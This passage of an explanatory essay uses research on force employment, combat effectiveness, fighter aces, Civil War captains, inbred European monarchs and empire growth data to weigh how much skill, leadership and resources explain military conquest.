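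This is good evidence against measuring power by counting soldiers, but it does not settle whether resources matter more than skill, because income per head reflects both. A rich society has better weapons, which are a starting resource, but also experienced managers, mechanics and officers who know how to run a large organisation, and much of what they know is institutional technique. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army killed about 11,000 opponents and lost 49 men. Its machine guns and rifles were decisive, but so was the organisation that got them and their ammunition to Sudan.

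A better loss ratio also doesn't guarantee victory. In the Winter War, Finland inflicted far more casualties than it suffered, but it still lost, partly because the Soviet Union had many more soldiers.

### How armies use what they have

Stephen Biddle argued in his 2004 book *Military Power* that the most neglected cause of victory is force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its soldiers and weapons. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that he sorted existing theories by whether they emphasise numbers, technology or force employment. According to a 2005 scholarly review, also titled *Military Power*, he gives force employment as big a role as the size and technology of the armies.

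Biddle's argument starts from the firepower of machine guns and artillery, which by 1914 had made it suicidal for masses of soldiers to cross open ground. During the First World War, armies developed methods for surviving it, which Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy from shooting back. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together, and commanders defend in depth and hold troops in reserve.

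An army that has mastered these methods loses relatively little when its enemy gets better weapons, because most of its soldiers are hard to see and hit, while an army that hasn't loses more with each improvement. A large army also gains little from its size if enemy fire destroys it before it can fight, so on this account resources and technique multiply each other's effects.

If Biddle is right, forecasts based on equipment should be badly wrong when one army is much more skilled than the other. Before the 1991 Gulf War, even the closest such forecast of American losses was more than twice the actual figure, and most were more than ten times too high. These errors fit Biddle's view but don't prove it, because the forecasters may have underestimated American technology as well as American skill.

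Biddle's theory has also had trouble with a later war. *Blitzkrieg reconsidered?* (2015) applied his formal model to the five-day war between Russia and Georgia in 2008 and found that it did not match the result. The paper suggests that technology and tactics may not be enough to explain battlefield outcomes, and examines the role of morale and unit cohesion. One short war cannot refute a general theory, but it does show that good methods may be of little use to soldiers unwilling to use them.

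The modern system is a clear example of institutional technique. Armies teach it to thousands of officers, and it works without a genius in command. It is also hard to adopt, and Biddle thinks many states fail because the methods are complex and demand painful political and social compromises. An opponent may therefore be unable to copy a better way of fighting even after seeing it work, which would give a skilled attacker more time than the simplest models of learning predict. But Biddle's evidence comes from the twentieth century, and the methods he describes are responses to modern firepower, so skill may not have mattered equally when soldiers fought with swords.

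### Dupuy's effectiveness values

Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and military historian, tried to measure differences in skill. He estimated each side's strength from its soldiers and weapons, adjusted for conditions such as terrain and whether the side was attacking or defending, and compared the predicted result with the actual one. If two forces had equal estimated strength but one did 1.2 times as well, he gave it a combat effectiveness value of 1.2. By his best-known estimate, 100 German soldiers in the Second World War were worth about 120 American or British ones.

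A 20 percent advantage is important between large modern armies, but it is much less than a small force needs to beat a large one in open battle. Under Lanchester's linear law, a side outnumbered ten to one has to be 10 times as effective as its opponent, and under his square law 100 times. With the lower exponent estimated from real battles, the figure is still about five. If Dupuy's 20 percent is typical of the gap between competent armies, conquests by very small forces must have depended on a much larger gap or on avoiding open battle.

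The main problem with Dupuy's values is that they are what remains after he has accounted for everything else. If he scored German tanks too low, German soldiers would look better than they were. Surprise, good luck or an error in the casualty records could have the same effect. Once an analyst has adjusted the values to make the model reproduce a battle, that battle can't count as evidence that the values are right, so they have to be tested by predicting other battles.

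The values also depend on the rest of Dupuy's system. The Dupuy Institute's *Scoring Weapons And Aggregation In Trevor Dupuy’s Combat Models* (2018) warns against expecting valid casualty estimates from weapon scores produced by a different method and combined with curves derived from historical battles. For the same reason, a value of 1.2 means little outside the model that produced it.

The predictions are also hard to test because it is not always clear who won. *Validating A Combat Model (Part VI)* (Lawrence, 1997) reviews the battles where a later version of Dupuy's model picked the wrong winner. In one First World War night action, the attackers had half the defenders' strength, and the model predicted that they would gain no ground and lose. They gained no ground, as predicted, but their score in the historical record for accomplishing their mission was 6, and Lawrence lists the battle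 among the model's failures.

To plan for a war, an army needs to know how effective its opponent will be. In 1991, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment received a feasibility study on this problem, Hartley, Posen and colleagues' *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*. Estimates of effectiveness from past battles help only if armies keep their relative quality from one war to the next.

### Why weak prediction does not make resources unimportant

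States that expect to lose a war often give in, pay tribute or find an ally instead of fighting, so the wars in these datasets are not a random sample of possible wars. The capability ratio's poor record in predicting winners is therefore weak evidence that resources hardly matter.

Suppose 200 small states each face a larger neighbour. Half have ordinary armies, with a 5 percent chance of winning, and half have excellent ones, with a 45 percent chance. If every small state fought, the larger side would win 75 percent of the wars. If the states with ordinary armies gave in without a fight, the larger side would win only 55 percent of the wars that took place. Size would look almost irrelevant, even though it was as much of an advantage as before and the larger states had won half of the disputes without a battle.

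Attackers choose their wars too. Lindley and Schildkraut found that before 1900, the states that started wars won more than 70 percent of the time. That may be because attacking is an advantage, or because rulers were fairly good at picking opponents they could beat. The second possibility matters for judging conquerors, because choosing a vulnerable target is a skill that a comparison of the two armies on the battlefield will miss.

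*The Balance of Power and War* gives some direct evidence of selection. In data on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014, the stronger country was more likely to start a confrontation, but pairs with a greater imbalance of power were less likely to have one. The chapter treats these results as contradictory and as a warning that findings depend heavily on study design. The warning is fair, but both results can be true. Suppose two equal neighbours each start five confrontations in a century, while in an unequal pair the stronger starts six and the weaker starts one. The stronger country starts most of the unequal pair's confrontations, but that pair has seven in total, compared with ten for the equal pair. The chapter also finds that the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the chance of conflict, so this evidence does not show that selection is strong enough to hide a large effect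 of resources.

Selection should also be weaker when the two sides know little about each other. European courts had watched one another's armies for centuries and could guess which wars were hopeless. Atahualpa had never seen Spanish soldiers fight when he agreed to meet Pizarro. Records of wars between familiar opponents may therefore understate how much an attacker can gain from an ability the defender does not know about.

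Even with a random sample of wars, a weak link between resources and victory would not mean that luck decided the rest. If well-drilled armies always beat badly drilled ones, but nobody recorded how well each army was drilled, the outcomes would look random in the data even though chance played no part. Dupuy would have called much of the unexplained variation combat effectiveness. That variation includes luck, institutional technique, individual brilliance and errors in the data, which country-level figures cannot separate. Separating brilliance from technique requires records of the same army under different commanders.

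## Do able commanders and rulers win more?

Some commanders would win many battles in a row even if ability made no difference, so a long run of victories doesn't by itself prove that a commander was great. Testing whether able leaders win more requires an estimate of how much success luck alone would produce, and a measure of ability that doesn't depend on who won.

### What luck alone produces

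If every battle were a coin toss, a commander would have a 1 in 32 (1/2⁵) chance of winning five in a row. Out of 1,000 commanders who each fought five battles, about 31 would win them all.

In a well-known story, the physicist Enrico Fermi makes this calculation during the Second World War. He asks General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, how many generals are great. Groves says about three in every hundred, and defines a great general as one who has won five major battles in a row. Fermi replies that chance would produce the same number. In *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?*, Hunter finds the story in a management book by W. Edwards Deming, who took it from the historian John Keegan's *The Face of Battle*. Keegan introduces it with "there is a story", so the conversation may never have happened.

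The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that great generals are merely lucky, because in the story Groves guesses at three in a hundred without counting anyone. To show that luck explains winning streaks, someone would have to count the generals who won five battles in a row and find no more of them than expected by chance.

A mixture of luck and skill is also possible. Suppose that a tenth of a country's generals are so able that they win 70 percent of their battles, while the rest win half. After five battles each, about 4.5 percent of the generals have won all five. A perfect record raises the chance that a general is one of the able ones from 10 percent to 37 percent, so it is evidence of ability, but most generals who have one are still ordinary. Streaks are even less impressive in longer careers, because a general who fights 20 evenly matched battles has a 25 percent chance of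 winning five in a row at some point.

The problem also arises outside armies. Deutsch and Madow (1961) asked in *A note on the appearance of wisdom in large bureaucratic organizations* whether chance alone would make at least one person in a large organisation look wise.

### Fighter aces

Fighter pilots are easier to study than generals because there were thousands of them and their air forces counted their victories. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Theory of aces* examines the records of 2,894 German fighter pilots from the First World War. The most famous, Manfred von Richthofen, had 80 credited victories. If each fight had been a coin toss, the chance of winning 80 in a row would have been about one in a trillion trillion, which seems to rule out luck.

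But the German pilots won far more often than they lost, with 6,759 credited victories and 810 defeats, counting pilots killed or captured as defeats. Simkin and Roychowdhury suggest several reasons. Fighter pilots often attacked aircraft with weaker weapons, some victories were probably counted more than once, and a German who was shot down could often land behind his own lines. The average pilot lost only 10.7 percent of his recorded fights. At that rate, the chance of 80 straight victories is about 1 in 8,500, and the chance that at least one of the 2,894 pilots would manage it is 29 percent. Richthofen's record could therefore be luck, even if all the pilots were equally good.

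The pilots were probably not equally good. About 25 percent lost their first recorded fight, but only 7 percent of those who reached a fifth fight lost it, and after about ten fights the loss rate settled at around 3 percent. This could be because the weaker pilots died early or because pilots learned. Simkin and Roychowdhury accept that both happened and that their data can't separate the two, but their main estimate assumes that each pilot's skill was fixed. On that assumption, Richthofen most likely had a 2.5 percent chance of losing any given fight, and about 27 percent of pilots were at least as good. They conclude that the top aces owed their scores mostly to luck.

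This conclusion is only half right, because skill, whether inborn or learned, largely determined which pilots had any hope of reaching 80 straight wins. A pilot with a 2.5 percent chance of losing each fight has a 13 percent chance of winning 80 in a row, more than a thousand times the chance of a pilot with the average loss rate. For a pilot who loses a quarter of his fights, the chance is about one in ten billion. Luck then had a large part in deciding which of the good pilots reached 80.

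Opportunity also mattered. If 27 percent of the pilots were as good as Richthofen and had all kept fighting until they lost, about 100 of them would have reached 80 victories, but only he did. Many pilots joined shortly before the war ended, and more than 800 never won a fight and were never wounded or shot down, so they may not have sought combat. Similarly, many people may have had Cortés's abilities but never had ships, soldiers and an empire within reach.

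Fame makes the winners look even more exceptional than their records do. In a companion paper, Simkin and Roychowdhury compared the victories of 392 German aces with the number of web pages that mentioned them, and their results suggest that fame grows exponentially with victories. If the same is true of conquerors, a slightly luckier one could end up far more famous.

### Ranking generals

A general's record is harder to interpret than a pilot's because a general doesn't fight alone. The data analyst Ethan Arsht tried to rank thousands of generals by adapting baseball statistics that estimate how much a player is worth to a team. Napoleon came first, according to InsideHook's *The Greatest Tactical General in History by the Numbers*.

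Like the replacement test, the idea compares a general with an ordinary substitute, but it needs better data than Arsht had. He took his battles from Wikipedia and warned that the entries could be imperfect or inconsistent. Wikipedia also covers some wars in far more detail than others, and a general's score leaves out any defeat that nobody wrote about.

Rankings of this kind also tend to reward long careers. Suppose a general scores a point for every victory beyond the number an ordinary general would have won. If an ordinary general wins half the time, someone who wins 26 battles out of 40 scores 6, while someone who wins 5 out of 5 scores only 2.5. The first may well deserve the higher rank, because we have far more evidence about him, but the score mixes how good a general was with how often he fought, and Napoleon fought very often.

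Even with perfect records, we could not tell how much of Napoleon's success came from his own skill and how much from his army's technique, since any French general using that technique might have won more than half of his battles. To separate the two, we need cases in which the same soldiers got a new leader.

### Captains in the American Civil War

This happened thousands of times in the American Civil War (1861–65). A captain in the Union army, which fought for the northern states, led a company of up to about 100 soldiers. The average company had three or four captains during the war. *Frontline Leadership* (Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich, 2025) used the records of 2.2 million Union soldiers to measure how well each captain kept his men from deserting.

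Desertion is a reasonable test of leadership in this army because captains could do little to prevent it by force. About 220,000 soldiers deserted, and the army executed only 147 of them. Most of the men were volunteers, and harsh punishment might have discouraged others from enlisting.

Ferrara and colleagues estimated how many soldiers deserted under each captain, using only weeks without fighting and accounting for the size of the company, the soldiers' backgrounds, the week of the war and the colonel in charge of the regiment. Because these estimates used no data from battles, the researchers could then test without circularity whether captains who kept their men together in camp also did so in the 19 largest land battles.

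Soldiers under better captains were less likely to desert in battle. From the day of a battle to two days after it, desertions rose by 2.5 percent in companies whose captains were above the median and by 4.3 percent in the others. A captain who was one standard deviation better reduced a soldier's chance of deserting on the main day of a battle by 1.6 percentage points, which is a large effect given that the average chance was 3.9 percent.

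When a captain died in battle, his company got a new one, who might be better or worse. These deaths provided a natural experiment, in which chance varies a cause and researchers can estimate its effect almost as in a trial. When the new captain was better, desertions in the next battle fell by about 7 percent. The army had not been sending its best captains to the most troubled or the most reliable companies, so the better captain probably caused the drop.

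The captains also improved quickly over their first three or four months on the job and then levelled off. Ferrara and colleagues describe this improvement as modest compared with the lasting differences between captains.

Age, wealth, literacy and occupation before the war did not predict who would be a good captain, and the army was no more likely to promote good captains than bad ones. In the early years soldiers elected their own officers, and these elections were often popularity contests. An army with a reliable way to recognise good captains would have had an advantage that looked like individual brilliance but came from its method of choosing them.

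These results show that leaders of similar forces can differ a great deal, but they measure desertion rather than victory. Better captains' companies also suffered more deaths in battle, and the captains themselves were more likely to die, perhaps because they led by example.

Captains also accounted for more of the variation in desertion than colonels or generals did. This suggests that cohesion in a large army depends more on its hundreds of junior officers than on its commander. The commander may matter more in a small expedition. Pizarro's 168 men were closer in number to a company than to an army, so his ability to hold them together could have mattered as much as a good captain's did.

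### Inbreeding and the ability of kings

Rulers decide which wars to fight, whom to appoint and when to make peace, so their ability could affect conquest in ways that a captain's can't. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer tested this with data on 339 monarchs in 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. About a fifth of the reigns were regencies, mostly because the heir was too young to govern.

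Ottinger and Voigtländer took their measure of rulers' ability from Frederick Adams Woods, a lecturer in biology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 1913 book, Woods used histories and reference works to grade each ruler's intellect. He judged 123 of the 339 rulers to be clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and 88 neither. He also graded how well each state did in areas such as finance, trade, war and public order. To avoid depending on his opinion of the states, Ottinger and Voigtländer also used maps of Europe's borders to calculate how much territory each state gained or lost during a reign.

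A ruler one standard deviation more able than another in the same state gained about 11 percent more territory. One standard deviation is slightly less than the difference between a middling ruler and a capable one on Woods's scale.

This doesn't prove that ability caused the gains. Historians may judge a king able because they know his kingdom grew, and a flourishing state may give its princes a better education. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore looked for what economists call an instrument, in this case something that made some rulers less able by accident and had no other effect on their states.

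Royal inbreeding offers a way to test whether a ruler's ability matters. For centuries, Europe's ruling families married their own relatives, and the crown usually passed to the eldest son whether or not he was fit to rule. Children of related parents are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, which can impair their mental ability. Geneticists measure this risk with the coefficient of inbreeding, the probability that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 percent for a child of first cousins, 12.5 percent for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 percent for a child of siblings.

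Two kings of Spain show how much inbreeding could vary within one state. Carlos II, who became king in 1665, was the son of an uncle and niece, and his family had intermarried for so long that his inbreeding coefficient was 25.4 percent. He couldn't talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under his rule. Carlos III, who took the throne in 1759, had a coefficient of only 3.9 percent. Woods called him "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere", and Spain did well under him.

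To estimate the effect of ability across all the states, Ottinger and Voigtländer took three steps:

1. They compared inbreeding with ability. Rulers who were one standard deviation more inbred were about 0.29 standard deviations less able.
2. They compared inbreeding with territory. Rulers who were one standard deviation more inbred ended their reigns with about 4.7 percent less land.
3. They divided the second result by the first. If losing 0.29 standard deviations of ability costs 4.7 percent of a state's territory, a full standard deviation is worth 4.7/0.29, or about 16 percent.

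The last step is valid only if inbreeding affected territory entirely through ability. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, so the data are consistent with an effect anywhere from about 7 to 25 percent.

### Could something else explain the result?

Inbreeding would be a bad instrument for ruler ability if kings married their cousins because their states were already in trouble. Their more inbred children would then inherit failing states, so inbreeding would be linked to poor results even if ability made no difference.

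Ottinger and Voigtländer address this by separating two sources of a ruler's inbreeding. One was his parents' close relationship, which the families knew about and chose. The other was marriages in earlier generations, many of them too tangled for anyone to keep track of. When the analysis uses only the inbreeding from those earlier marriages, the estimated effect of ability on territory is 21 percent, although the estimate is less precise. A state's performance in one reign also did not predict the ability of its next ruler.

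The families also don't seem to have known that inbreeding was harmful. In *Supplement to History’s Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer report that they asked six historians of European monarchy whether they had seen evidence of such knowledge, and none had. The Church restricted marriages between cousins, but not for medical reasons, and popes usually let monarchs ignore the rule.

Inbreeding may not have done its damage only through intellect, since more inbred rulers were also less emotionally stable. In a rough calculation, intellect accounted for about three-quarters of the effect of inbreeding on Woods's overall grade for the state, and for 63 percent of its effect on territory. Height, strength and length of life played no clear part. Some of the 16 percent may therefore reflect a steadier temperament rather than greater intellect.

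### Can we trust Woods's grades?

The obvious objection to the study is that Woods graded both the rulers and their states, and he believed that the ruling families were naturally superior and that intermarriage preserved their talents.

Ottinger and Voigtländer checked Woods's grades by asking a research assistant to grade the rulers again from online encyclopedias, without using Woods's work. The assistant reached a clear judgement on 171 rulers, agreeing with Woods about 98 of them and giving the opposite grade to 20. The correlation between the two sets of grades was about 0.5. In an earlier check, the psychologist Edward Thorndike had several people grade members of Europe's royal families. Their grades had higher correlations, between 0.73 and 0.82, both with one another and with Woods's.

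When Ottinger and Voigtländer used their own grades for both rulers and states, the link between ability and performance fell from 0.62 to 0.46 but remained clear. This suggests that Woods's personal prejudices don't explain the whole link. Hindsight could still inflate it, because an assistant who reads in an encyclopedia that a king doubled his realm may also conclude that the king was able.

A better answer is that the measures of inbreeding and territory don't rely on Woods's grades, so the finding that more inbred rulers ended up with less land would stand even if all those grades were worthless.

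The 16 percent figure does depend on Woods's grades. Ottinger and Voigtländer argue that his bias works against them, because he expected inbred rulers to be more capable but still graded them lower. This makes it more credible that inbreeding reduced ability. But if Woods was too generous to inbred rulers, inbreeding reduced their ability by more than the 0.29 standard deviations in his data. The estimate divides the lost territory by that reduction, so 16 percent would be too high.

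### Fewer wars, but more victories

Able rulers gained territory despite fighting less often. A ruler one standard deviation more able was about 30 percentage points less likely to take part in any international war. When such rulers did fight, the share of battles they lost was about 14 percentage points lower. Ottinger and Voigtländer conclude that capable rulers chose their wars wisely.

This is plausible, and it fits the evidence that states that started wars before 1900 usually won them. But the data show only who took part in a war, not who started it. Neighbours may have preferred to attack weak kings, in which case able rulers avoided some wars by looking dangerous. The battle results are also ambiguous, because a ruler who fights only weak opponents will win more of his battles even if his generals are no better than anyone else's.

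Much of an able ruler's value seems to have come from decisions made before the fighting began. Comparing how two commanders handled the same battle would miss those decisions.

European states also gained land through marriage and inheritance, not only war. James VI of Scotland, for example, greatly enlarged the territory he ruled in 1603, when he inherited the English throne from his childless cousin Elizabeth. Ottinger and Voigtländer found similar results after leaving out the reigns that such unions affected, but their 16 percent estimate still covers territorial growth by all means, including negotiation.

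### Rulers who could act freely

Ability mattered much less when a ruler had to share power. Ottinger and Voigtländer scored how much each monarch's authority was limited, for example by a strong parliament, in the years before the reign began. Among monarchs without substantial limits, a one standard deviation increase in ability brought roughly 14 percent more territory. The estimated effect among constrained monarchs was slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

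England is the clearest example. Before 1600, the ability of its monarchs was strongly related to how well the state did. After 1600, when Parliament became much more powerful, the relationship disappeared.

The general result rests on few cases, because only about 5 percent of the reigns count as constrained. But a separate measure, based on how often parliaments met, gives the same pattern. It also makes sense that a parliament would limit both the harm a foolish king could do and the good a clever one could.

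If this is right, ability should matter most for leaders whom nobody can overrule. A conquistador months away from his king had much of this freedom, although he still had to keep his men's loyalty.

### What happens when leaders die

Sudden deaths come closer to the replacement test than a comparison of different kings, because the leader changes while the country stays the same. The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. If leaders made no difference, economic growth should have changed no more after these deaths than at other times. The effects were strongest when autocrats died, and Ottinger and Voigtländer report that Jones and Olken found a change in growth of about 2.1 percentage points in autocracies. This fits the evidence from Europe's unconstrained monarchs.

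Assassination attempts can provide a similar comparison. Whether a bullet kills a ruler or just misses may depend on chance, so countries where the attempt failed show what might have happened if the ruler had lived in countries where it succeeded.

The study of natural deaths is good evidence that individual leaders matter, but it doesn't show which of their qualities mattered. Jones and Olken had no direct measure of ability. They had to infer it from growth before and after the death, and although the timing of the death was random, the choice of successor was not. Later work by Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, covering 1875 to 2004, found that growth fell especially sharply after the unplanned loss of educated leaders. This suggests that ability matters, although educated leaders may also differ in other ways. Both studies also concern economic growth, and managing an economy is a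 different task from conquering a neighbour.

### From average effects to great conquests

An effect of 16 percent per reign matters for a kingdom but is tiny compared with the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Replacing a ruler whom Woods considered incapable with one he considered capable would have given a state about 44 percent more territory. A ruler would have needed an unrealistic level of ability, about 14 standard deviations above average, to make a state ten times larger through ability alone.

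Gains on that scale did sometimes happen, and in the most extreme reign in the data the state's territory grew more than thirtyfold. But Woods's grades account for only about 7 percent of the variation in territorial change. The rest must reflect luck, resources, inheritance, the weakness of neighbours and other causes, as well as mistakes in the grades. Knowing how able a European monarch was would therefore not have helped much in predicting who would make enormous gains, although the share of variation explained in a sample doesn't measure how much causal power ability has.

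Ability may also have mattered far more in some cases than it did on average. In the gambler's ruin model, a conqueror who starts with five of 100 units of territory and has a 50 percent chance of losing each battle has a 5 percent chance of taking everything. If his chance of losing each battle falls to 36 percent, a difference as large as one standard deviation of ability made, his chance of taking everything rises to 94 percent. Europe's able monarchs came nowhere near this. They fought fewer wars, their enemies could form alliances and replace lost armies, and by the later centuries they had to besiege strong fortresses after every victory. Where these obstacles were missing, the same difference in ability could have led to much larger gains.

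A more serious limitation is that the study mainly compares impaired rulers with ordinary ones, because the harm from inbreeding was concentrated among the most inbred 30 percent. It therefore provides very little evidence about genius, and no estimate of what an exceptional mind could add to an already competent government. Leaving out the monarchs who were at least as inbred as the child of an uncle and niece doesn't remove the effect, so the result doesn't depend on a few cases like Carlos II.

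Hereditary monarchs are also an unusual comparison group because they inherited power regardless of ability, so some were brilliant and others could barely function. Expedition leaders had to raise money, recruit followers and survive their rivals, which probably weeded out the least able. Replacing an expedition leader with the typical alternative might therefore have made less difference than replacing a king.

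## What data on whole empires explain

Few European reigns brought gains as large as the conquest of Peru, so the study of monarchs provides little evidence about conquests of that size. Records of whole empires include many enormous gains and show how fast empires grew, how long they lasted and where they arose, but they contain almost no information about the ability of the people who built them.

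### Measuring empires on maps

The political scientist Rein Taagepera compiled the best-known figures on the size of empires. He measured area because any figure for the power of an ancient state would be a guess, as he explains in *Size and duration of empires* (Taagepera, 1978). He traced borders in historical atlases with a planimeter, an instrument that measures the area inside an outline, and expected errors of about 10 percent.

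An empire's growth curve shows its area over time. Many of these curves begin with a slow rise, then a rapid one, then a levelling off, like the growth of bacteria that have plenty of food but limited space. *Empires*, a chapter of Taagepera's book with Miroslav Nemčok, *More People, Fewer States* (2024), gives the maximum size, rise time and duration of 98 major empires of the last 5,000 years. Rise time is how long an empire took to grow from 20 to 80 percent of its maximum size, and duration is how long it stayed above half of that size.

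Empires have become larger over time but no more durable. According to another chapter, *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires*, the largest tended to last about 180 years, or 100 if lesser major states are included. The median empire lasted 2.5 times as long as it took to rise, with huge variation.

The size of the largest states increased partly in jumps. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, finds that no state exceeded 1.1 million square kilometres before 650 BCE, and that the largest state has always covered at least 2.3 million since then. He attributes this jump to a new way of governing at a distance. Persian kings learned to give provincial governors real power without letting them become independent, and used relay stations to send messages faster. China later divided authority over each province among three officials who watched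 one another. If he is right, methods of government limited how much land even the ablest conqueror could hold.

### How the fastest empires fared

Taagepera's figures for the areas of empires at different dates allow a comparison between some of the fastest-growing empires and a slower one, the Ottoman empire. The times below assume that area changed steadily between his dates and use each empire's highest recorded area as its maximum.

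| Empire | Peak area (million km²) | Rise time (years) | Time above half of peak (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsha's, northern India | 1.0 | 12 | about 30 |
| Inca | 2.0 | 19 | about 50 |
| Seljuk Turks | 3.9 | 31 | about 100 |
| Mongol | 24 | 41 | about 85 |
| Islamic Caliphate | 11.1 | 66 | about 185 |
| Ottoman | 5.2 | 79 | about 400 |

These six make the link between slow growth and long life look stronger than it is. Across all his cases, Taagepera finds only a weak correlation, in which an empire that took four times as long to rise lasted about twice as long. Tibet's Tufan empire is a clear exception, because it already covered 2.8 million square kilometres at its first recorded date and lasted 580 years. Part of the link may be built into the definitions, because a state that collapses after 40 years can't have a rise time of 60 years.

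The Inca empire was itself the product of recent and rapid conquest when Pizarro arrived. The Incas had added nearly three-quarters of its area between 1471 and 1493, so many of its subjects had been under Inca rule for only a generation or two.

Growth after a founder's death gives a rough idea of how much an empire depended on one person. *More People, Fewer States* puts the average reign of a hereditary monarch at 19 years, and most of the rises in the table took longer than that. The Caliphate gained about four-fifths of its eventual area after Muhammad's death, and the Mongol empire gained more than two-fifths of its area after Genghis Khan's. By contrast, the Central Asian conqueror Timur's empire shrank under his heirs, from 4.4 million square kilometres at his death in 1405 to 2.7 million ten years later, and Harsha's empire broke up soon after he died.

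This is only a loose version of the replacement test. The successors in the Caliphate and the Mongol Empire may have been unusually able, and they inherited a large head start. Timur's empire may have lost territory after his death more because of how his family settled the succession than because it lacked his talent as a general. Still, the two largest empires in the table kept expanding for decades under new rulers, which is hard to explain by their founders' brilliance alone.

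A very short rise time can also mean that someone took over an existing state. Taagepera warns that most rise times of 20 years or less are questionable, partly because several of these empires were close to being older empires "under a new management". He raises the same doubt about Alexander, who may have created an empire or merely seized Persia's. Capturing a working government looks the same on a map as conquering every province separately, although it should take far less force.

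### How reliable are the areas?

Some of Taagepera's figures are badly out of date. Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires*, written by a specialist in ancient Persia, traces some of them to atlases from the 1960s. A later list that draws on his work includes a Median empire of 2.8 million square kilometres in Iran around 585 BCE, but since the 1980s most specialists have come to think that no such empire existed. Taagepera puts the Persian empire at 5.5 million square kilometres, but the modern countries it once ruled add up to 6.9 million.

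Book and Sword's follow-up post, *A Correction on Lists of Empires* (2020), compares Taagepera's areas with other researchers' estimates for the same empires. Most differ by about 50 percent in either direction. One empire's estimated area tripled, and another's fell by six-sevenths. These differences are much larger than the 10 percent error that Taagepera expected.

Errors in area affect the rise times less. If an atlas doubles an empire's true area throughout its history, the rise time stays the same. Uncertainty about the Median empire matters more, because it affects how much we think Cyrus, the founder of the Persian empire, achieved. He may have taken over a working state if the Medes already ruled most of Iran, but otherwise he had to build much more of it himself.

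A more basic limitation is that the data leave out failed attempts, such as that of a captain who died with his army in the first year. So the data can show how fast successful conquerors expanded, but not how often such attempts succeeded.

An empire's long life isn't good evidence of a skilful founder either. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) studied 168 empires that lasted 298 years on average. Their lifetimes fit a pattern in which every empire has the same risk of ending each year, about 1 in 300, however old it is. If some founders had built much more durable empires than others, there should be more very old empires than this pattern predicts, unless empires also weaken with age.

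### A simulation without leaders

If individual founders were decisive, it should be hard to predict where empires arise without knowing anything about them. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013), in *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, tried to do this for Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. Their simulation contains no kings or generals. It works as follows:

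1. A grid divides the land into squares, nominally 100 kilometres on each side. Each square has an elevation and is either farmland or not.
2. Only farming squares can attack or be conquered. Each begins as an independent state, and farming spreads to new squares at roughly the dates it did in history.
3. Farming squares next to the Eurasian steppe, the belt of grassland where people first fought from chariots and on horseback, start with advanced military technology. It spreads at random from neighbour to neighbour and is never lost.
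4. Each square can also gain or lose "ultrasocial" traits. These are customs and institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate, such as a professional bureaucracy or a shared religion. They are costly to maintain, so squares lose them far more easily than they gain them.
5. States attack neighbouring squares. A state's power depends on its number of squares multiplied by its average number of ultrasocial traits, and mountains help the defender.
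6. A conquered square may take on its conqueror's traits, through conversion, assimilation or the killing and expulsion of its people. This is more likely if the attacker has advanced military technology and less likely in the mountains.
7. Any state may fall apart into single squares. The risk rises with its size and falls with its ultrasocial traits.

If A is the attacker's power and D the defender's, the attack succeeds with probability

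(A − D) / (A + D)

In this model, an attacker three times as strong as the defender wins half the time, and one that is no stronger than the defender never wins. Weaker attackers do better under the ratio form of the contest success function, which with μ equal to 1 gives a side with a tenth of its opponent's strength about a 9 percent chance. A small state can still beat a larger one if its institutions are good enough, since ten squares with five traits each are about as powerful as fifty squares with one. But a victory like Pizarro's is possible only if technique makes the smaller side stronger, because a weaker attacker can't win through luck or clever generalship.

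To test the simulation, Turchin and colleagues mapped the large states that existed in each century and counted how often each of 2,647 farming squares belonged to one. They did this for each of three 1,000-year periods and compared the results with the average of 20 simulation runs. The model accounted for 65 percent of the variation with the best settings and about 50 percent or better across a broad range of settings, so the result doesn't depend on choosing exactly the right ones. In the simulation, the first large states appeared in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China, and later ones appeared in places such as western Europe and southern China.

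### Where the 16 percent comes from

Turchin and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see how much each contributed.

| Version of the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 48% |
| Military technology starts in random places | 17% |
| Military technology has no effect on whether the conquered adopt the conqueror's traits | 16% |

In the version of the model whose accuracy fell to 16 percent, states still fight and conquer one another. The only change is that military technology no longer makes conquered squares more likely to adopt the winner's institutions. Press reports turned this result into a claim about war, though. Air & Space Magazine's *3,000 Years of Human History, Described in One Set of Mathematical Equations* reports that the researchers took away both conflict and the development of military technology.

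In the model, military technology makes victory more thorough but isn't part of the formula for power, so the result also doesn't show that horses and chariots won battles. Simulated states with good institutions win more often, their institutions replace those of the losers, and larger states become possible. The model represents these institutions as abstract traits, and the test compares only the resulting map of states with history, so it provides no direct evidence that real bureaucracies or religions spread this way.

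Much of the fit comes from large states being more common near the steppe. In a separate statistical analysis by the same team, distance from the steppe was the best predictor of how often a place belonged to a large state, followed by how long people had farmed there, then elevation. Together the three accounted for 42 percent of the variation. Currie, Turchin and colleagues later tested rival explanations with similar methods in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution* (2020) and again found that a long history of farming and closeness to the steppe predicted where large societies arose.

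### The steppe frontier and the Seshat tests

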